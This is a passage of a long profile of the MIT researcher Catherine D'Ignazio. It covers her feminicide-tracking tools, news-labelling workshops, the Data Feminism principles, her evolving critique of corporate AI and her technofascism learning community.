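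From 2023 the team designed and tested models with five Brazilian organisations. It has also started working with Femicide Count Kenya on a Swahili model. Through Northeastern University's *Counterdata Network*, Bhargava's side of the collaboration offers similar alerts to groups that track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy.

### Labelling how the news describes a killing

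The alerts find articles but don't change how those articles are written. Activists had long complained that reporters blamed victims or treated each killing as an isolated tragedy. In late 2024 the team began asking whether technology could help improve the reporting. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes the result. Harini Suresh, who worked on the alerts in D'Ignazio's lab and now has her own lab at Brown University, is the senior author, and D'Ignazio is a co-author.

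79 people from 35 countries took part, including activists, journalists and researchers. At an online workshop in December 2024, 50 of them read articles in small groups and marked good and bad practices from a draft list. Good practices included giving a hotline number and describing the killing as part of a wider problem. Bad ones included blaming the victim and quoting a neighbour who called the killer a good father. Participants added other practices to the list, such as using the passive voice to excuse a perpetrator.

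The team had hoped for one list that would work everywhere, but this proved impractical. The English example "passionate outburst" became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give a crime's exact location.

The researchers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people in May 2025, and in English, with 14 people that July. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, and they agreed on a working list, which the researchers call a "tactical consensus". The English speakers came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and found it much harder to agree. Sharing a language evidently mattered less than knowing the same newspapers, laws and stereotypes.

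Afterwards, 28 people went on labelling articles on their own, averaging 15.5 each, or roughly 430 annotations in total. They earned $40, plus up to $150 more depending on how many they did. The organisers also ran a group chat and weekly calls, because the material was distressing and data labelling is usually solitary. The process was slow, and some payments arrived late because the universities weren't set up to pay people in so many countries.

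The project has produced a dataset and a method, but no finished tool. Participants suggested many uses for AI but also worried that it would invent facts or make every story sound alike. One hoped that making the dataset would teach people enough that the AI system "may ultimately be unnecessary". The researchers took this possibility seriously and left open whether to build the system.

### *Counting Feminicide*

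In *Counting Feminicide* (MIT Press, 30 April 2024), D'Ignazio describes both the activists' methods and the making of the tools. Like *Data Feminism*, the book went through public review and is free to read online. She also ran a free online book club in English, Spanish and Portuguese, which the podcast Reimagining the Internet announced with its episode *Do You Want to Use Data to Fight for Justice?*. Yuce (2026), reviewing the book in the *International Journal of Communication*, writes that D'Ignazio treats data science as a political practice rather than a neutral technical tool.

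The book's main addition to the papers is what D'Ignazio calls restorative/transformative data science. Restoration means dealing with the immediate effects of violence by helping families and communities heal and recover dignity and rights. Transformation means working over a longer period to dismantle the conditions that allow the violence.

The interviews contain good evidence of restoration, such as the daughter who wanted her mother in the database, but it is much harder to demonstrate that the project has led to transformation. The alerts help activists find more cases, but that doesn't show that a law has changed or that fewer women are dying. Lucchesi made a similar point in her interview, saying that entering a woman in the database wasn't justice on its own, though it felt like giving her a little peace.

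### Other research, tenure and honours

The lab also studies subjects other than feminicide. Wonyoung So, a graduate student who also worked on the alerts, has studied housing data. Landlords can buy detailed information about prospective tenants, but a tenant can rarely find out whether a landlord evicts unusually many people. Some cities publish housing records, but the records are so fragmented and inconsistent that they are hard to use. D'Ignazio told MIT's Department of Urban Studies and Planning that she wouldn't have taken up the topic by herself. She also wrote *The Abuse and Misogynoir Playbook* (2021), an essay on how institutions discredit Black women, with Katlyn Turner and Danielle Wood, who directs MIT's Space Enabled research group.

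MIT promoted D'Ignazio to associate professor with tenure from 1 July 2024 (MIT News, *Faculty receive promotions in the School of Architecture and Planning*). Later that year, *Counting Feminicide* won the Women's Studies/Women's Issues category of the American Book Fest's Best Book Awards, according to the MIT Media Lab. Data Against Feminicide has received an honorary mention in the STARTS Prize, which honours work that joins science, technology and the arts. The jury praised it for treating data as "a way to mourn, to resist, and to insist that every life counts".

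## What has she argued about AI, and how has her position moved?

D'Ignazio's views on AI start from the argument about data that she and Klein made in *Data Feminism*. She told Reimagining the Internet that the book grew out of her time at the Media Lab. When she arrived in 2012, people there were excited about big data and predictive analytics, but she heard "literally no conversations" about power or about what the data left out. Over the next few years, the press reported with shock that a soap dispenser could be racist, or that an Amazon hiring system could discriminate against women's résumés. D'Ignazio found such failures predictable, because she saw no reason to expect databases and algorithms to be free of inequality in an unequal world.

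### The argument of *Data Feminism*

Organisations with money and authority make most of the decisions about what to record, how to sort it and what to ignore. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), a literature review, cites the book's example of maternal health. Organisations can profit from knowing that a woman is pregnant but not from counting maternal deaths, so the data on deaths stays poor. The review also lists equitable representation in datasets among data feminism's demands.

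D'Ignazio doesn't think more representative training data is enough. Her MIT colleague Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that a facial recognition program couldn't detect her face until she put on a white mask. The software had been trained on a dataset that D'Ignazio called "heavily pale and male", and error rates for women with darker skin were about 35%. Several companies then trained their software on more varied faces. But D'Ignazio told Tufts Now that Black Americans are already among the most heavily surveilled people in the country, so a system that recognises them better may not benefit them. Better data can still prevent some harms, such as the arrest of someone the software has mistaken for a suspect, but whether the police should be using the software is a separate question.

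People still ask D'Ignazio why she and Klein talk about feminism rather than data justice or data equity, since they cover much more than gender. She considers this a legitimate question and answers that feminism is the scholarship and activism they draw on, and that other people can write about data from other traditions.

### The seven principles

Klein and D'Ignazio turned the argument into seven principles, which can be tested on the campus assault figures mentioned earlier. A college's official count is roughly the number of assaults multiplied by the share that survivors report. If two colleges of the same size each have 100 assaults in a year, and survivors report 30 at the first and 5 at the second, the second looks six times safer, but its students just find it harder to come forward. The principles could apply to these figures as follows.

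| Principle | What it asks of people who work with data | Campus assault figures |
|---|---|---|
| Examine power | Analyse how power operates in the world | The college publishes the count and benefits from a low one |
| Challenge power | Work against unequal power and towards justice | Students run an anonymous survey and compare it with the official count |
| Elevate emotion and embodiment | Value what people know from living and feeling | Survivors explain what reporting was like, or why they didn't report |
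| Rethink binaries and hierarchies | Question the gender binary and other oppressive ways of classifying people | A form with only "male" and "female" hides assaults on non-binary students |
| Embrace pluralism | Combine perspectives, with priority for local, Indigenous and experiential knowledge | Analysts talk to survivors and counsellors as well as administrators |
| Consider context | Treat data as the product of unequal social relations | A low count may mean few assaults or few reports |
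| Make labor visible | Recognise everyone whose work produces the data | The college credits the advocates who help survivors file reports |

Considering the context reveals the problem, but it can't show which of the two colleges is safer, because a low count sometimes does mean fewer assaults. To find out, someone would have to estimate the reporting rate, perhaps with the anonymous survey.

### From audits to participation

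D'Ignazio was already applying these ideas to machine learning in the spring the book came out. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article about her under the headline "Data Is Never a Raw, Truthful Input – and It Is Never Neutral". Suggested remedies include more diverse teams, who would ask harder questions about a system's data and design. According to the summary, COVID-19 counts could also miss people without health insurance who never got tested.

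By 2022 she was putting more weight on outside scrutiny. She praised journalists and social scientists who audit algorithms by judging a program's results when they can't see its code. Her example was ProPublica's investigation of a program that many judges used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. ProPublica found that the program was biased against Black defendants. Its maker disputed this, arguing that the scores were about equally accurate for both groups. People can therefore still disagree after an audit about which kind of fairness matters, and D'Ignazio wanted them to debate that in public. "It can't only be big tech deciding," she told Tufts Now, and it couldn't only be big government either.

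She also described the feminicide alerts as "participatory artificial intelligence", in which the community guides each step. Later that year, in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, she and her co-authors complained that much fairness research audits flawed systems after they are built, without addressing the deeper inequalities. They wanted to start from those inequalities when deciding what to build.

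The activists' influence on the alerts is the best evidence for this approach. The team had imagined a system that would find cases, verify them and put them straight into the database. In *On Data Science and a Quest for Justice*, from MIT's Department of Urban Studies and Planning, D'Ignazio recalls that the activists "pushed back". They saw bearing witness to the deaths as an important part of the work, even though it was painful, and an engineer trying to save them time would probably have automated it.

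D'Ignazio was wary of generative AI when it took off. Data-Pop Alliance's *Data Feminism in the AI Era* describes a November 2023 webinar where she said that systems trained on existing data would probably worsen existing inequalities, and were already doing so. The host showed AI-generated pictures of a powerful country's president (Donald Trump in an imperial setting) and of a houseworker (a woman, often sexualised). D'Ignazio didn't trust the industry's leaders, who were mostly white, male and from the Global North, to correct such biases, and looked to journalists and civil society to hold them to account. She also brought up how much water these systems use.

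The following spring, she told Reimagining the Internet that companies like Google and Meta don't build relationships with the people who will eventually use their systems. She thought a different kind of technology would need investment "that wouldn't be driven by profit".

### Restating the principles for AI

Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) revisit the seven principles in *Data Feminism for AI*. The first, examining power, changes the most. They write that in 2020 they did not yet have to deal with the "near-total 'capture'" of AI research by corporations, so examining power now has to include economic power and capitalism. One of their examples is tenant screening, in which landlords buy scores based on eviction records, arrest records and credit histories. These data are often poor in quality and reflect a racially unequal housing market. Klein and D'Ignazio would like AI that gives tenants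 comparable information about landlords.

In co-written work, D'Ignazio calls both predictive and generative AI "status quo machines", for two reasons. Models learn from data about the past, with all its inequalities, and they favour the most probable output, whereas feminists think unusual cases are often more informative. The first reason is stronger than the second. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, but developers can make it choose less likely words more often, and further training can change the probabilities themselves. People can therefore counteract models' tendency to reproduce existing patterns.

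Klein and D'Ignazio suggest ways to do so. Borrowing a comparison from the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, they note that scientists use climate models to project the most probable future so that people can avoid it, and that a language model's biased answers could similarly show where to intervene. In D'Ignazio's lab, Wonyoung So has used algorithms to compare ways of closing the wealth gap between Black and white families. In New Zealand, Indigenous-led researchers are training speech recognition systems to help revive the Māori language.

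The paper also calls for "the space to reject the use of AI if desired or required". Before starting a project, researchers should ask whether it needs technology. Collecting more data about people can put them at risk as well as help them, a problem the 2020 book calls the "paradox of exposure". A count of undocumented migrants, for example, might bring better services to a neighbourhood, but it would endanger the migrants if the immigration authorities obtained it.

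Klein and D'Ignazio acknowledge the limits of participation, citing Mona Sloane and colleagues' warning that it can be tokenistic or come too late to matter. It's also harder with large language models, because few organisations have the data and computing power to train one. But Klein and D'Ignazio overstate the contrast between their approach and the usual one when they write that the many tools built without consultation "lack both users and use". ChatGPT already had an enormous number of users by then, and OpenAI had not designed it with the communities it affects. Consultation may make a tool fit its users better, but many tools become popular without it.

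### Present and future harms

The paper contains D'Ignazio's clearest published remarks on AI risk. She and Klein write that people in positions of power "sound the alarm on future hypothetical harm", such as AI robots developing nuclear weapons, and on moral "alignment". They contrast this with the work of equally expert researchers, many of them women, queer people or people of colour, who have been documenting what AI systems do now. One of their examples is LAION, a large public collection of images and captions. Teams led by Black women found racist and pornographic material in it, but the organisers withdrew it only after white researchers at Stanford had repeated the work. Klein and D'Ignazio also point to the skewed gender balance among signatories of the "AI pause" letter, a 2023 appeal to halt training of the most powerful models for six months.

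This is mainly a complaint about whose warnings get attention. Klein and D'Ignazio don't examine how likely the future harms are. The division is also less clean than they suggest, since alignment usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend, which includes many present failures. And they insist on "preventative evaluation" of models, which many people worried about future harms also want. D'Ignazio doesn't appear to have made a separate statement on superintelligence, existential risk or AI safety research, and these few sentences are too little to infer her views from.

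### Two possible new principles

Klein and D'Ignazio thought two subjects needed more than reinterpreting their existing principles. The first is the environment. They note that Google used 5.6 billion gallons of water in a year, 20% more than the year before, and that an average Meta data centre uses as much electricity as 150,000 homes. Neither figure is for AI alone. They argue that wealthy users in the Global North get most of the benefits, while people in the Global South, especially women, bear more of the damage from climate change. They suggest drawing on ecofeminism and on *cuerpo-territorio*, an idea from Indigenous feminists in Latin America that treats body and land as one connected system. Valdivia (2025) has since taken up the subject in *Data Ecofeminism*, calling for an urgent reassessment of the race to build generative AI.

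The second is consent. They start from Planned Parenthood's FRIES model of sexual consent, which says that consent should be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Pornographic deepfakes fail this test, and so does much of the data that companies use to train models. A photographer whose pictures a company took from the web to train a model never agreed to that specific use, and it would be hard to reverse because developers can't easily remove one person's work from a finished model.

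Klein and D'Ignazio also report that feminists have criticized the model as too individual, too simple and too binary, and they'd prefer something "queer, collective and/or interdependent". They don't explain how a group would give or withdraw consent, or what happens when its members disagree. The paper presents both ideas as proposals rather than finished principles.

### Can the principles guide technical choices?

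Researchers have used the principles. *Come to us first* (2024), a study of partnerships between community organisations and AI projects, lists applications in disaster relief, non-profit work, textile design and COVID-19 data. *I Am Human, Just Like You* (2024), on accessibility research, reprints all seven in an appendix. But citing or reprinting the principles doesn't show that they changed anything.

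*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) turned the principles into tasks for language-processing researchers to do before, during and after writing a data statement, which documents where a dataset came from. *AI for Abolition?* (2025) applies them through participatory research and proposes a way to test how well language models align with the values of people working in transformative and restorative justice. In the news-labelling project, Gao and colleagues say three of the principles directly guided them: make labor visible, consider context and embrace pluralism.

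The most pointed criticism comes from the digital humanities, where scholars study culture with computers and where Klein works. *Why the Digital Humanities Haven’t Embraced Data Feminism*, a May 2026 post on the blog LaTeX Ninja'ing and the Digital Humanities, says that people cited the book, taught it and put it in project proposals, but that the momentum "didn't quite stick". Attention shifted to narrower and perhaps more concrete topics, such as the gender data gap. According to Digital Humanities Now (2026), the essay proposes that the field work out how to apply the principles to everyday research decisions. This is one scholar's impression of one field and doesn't measure uptake elsewhere, but the diagnosis is plausible.

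The feminicide alerts show this difficulty in practice. Someone has to choose the score an article needs before the system keeps it. A lower threshold would find more killings but also send activists more irrelevant stories about violence. The seven principles don't determine how many extra articles are worth reading to find one more case. They do suggest that the activists should decide, since they know the local news and do the reading. To do so, the activists still need an engineer to measure missed cases and false alarms.

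### Technofascism

In September 2026, the lab began a monthly online learning community called *Technofascism, Feminism and Democracy*, which runs until May 2027 and is open to anyone who accepts its code of conduct. D'Ignazio organises it with Alessandra Jungs de Almeida, an international relations scholar who also works on Data Against Feminicide; Becca Lewis, who studies right-wing ideas in Silicon Valley; and Erik Sandelin, a designer who wrote his doctoral thesis on choosing not to do things one can do. The programme covers fascism and the Black radical tradition in October, labour and platforms in November, and AI and eugenics in February.

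Technofascism is a new term for her. In 2024, she and Klein listed surveillance capitalism, oligarchic capitalism and neofeudalism as names for the system behind corporate AI, but not technofascism. The organisers mention alternatives such as digital authoritarianism and technofeudalism, and one of their four opening questions is whether technofascism is "an apt term".

Other writers disagree about what "technofascism" should describe. In *Technofascism* (2026), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh sees "striking resemblances" to historical fascism in the ways new technologies have changed control, organisation and ideology. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (2026), Toscano observes that critics often concentrate on the extreme opinions of technology billionaires, and asks whether a new form of capitalist power has emerged around their firms. Barrett's *Thinking About the ‘Tech Fascists’ and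 What to Do About Them* (2026) reviews a book by Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff that does without the word. They write of "Muskism", in which governments and individuals seek security by connecting to Elon Musk's infrastructure.

A billionaire's opinions are weak evidence about a whole industry. Contracts are better evidence, and the 2024 paper mentions some, including Amazon's cloud storage for US immigration enforcement. But they show only that a company serves the state, which companies also do in democracies. Justifying the word fascism would also require evidence that the state is using the technology to destroy democratic institutions or persecute particular groups. The course's first question is about this use of technology.

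D'Ignazio's next book, *10 Ways to Stop Technofascism*, is due from MIT Press in 2027. The announcement on the course page describes it as a guide to resistance for ordinary readers, with calls to abolish Big Tech, "refuse AI-fueled authoritarian violence" and create better technology. The announcement doesn't specify whether abolition means breaking the companies up, taking them into public ownership or something else. Still, it goes much further than her position in 2022, when she wanted Big Tech to stop making the decisions alone.

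### Building and refusing

D'Ignazio objects to particular owners and uses of AI, so she can consistently call for refusal while her lab builds classifiers that activists asked for and control. Refusal was part of *Data Feminism* from the start. Klein and D'Ignazio say they wrote it partly for people who wanted to refuse to work with data on political or personal grounds. The new book's announcement calls for building as well as refusal. In MIT's *Databases for Community Power*, an undated interview, D'Ignazio says she believes "fundamentally" that people can use technology for justice, even if it began in the military or has helped to maintain racial domination. She would rather use machine learning to build power for activists than "to make Jeff Bezos more money".

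She is also wary of overstating what such tools can do. According to Yuce, D'Ignazio opens a chapter of *Counting Feminicide* with a spoof news item announcing that an "MIT professor has solved feminicide", then describes the much slower work with the activists.

The practical difficulties are harder to resolve. A modest team can check and retrain the small models behind the alerts, but if Google disappeared, the system would lose one of its news sources. Activists would depend more on public or non-profit services, and someone would have to keep those running. D'Ignazio told MIT that her own field rewards researchers for building "novel little doodads" and then throwing them away, and that tools people rely on the way they rely on WhatsApp or Google Docs need long-term maintenance.
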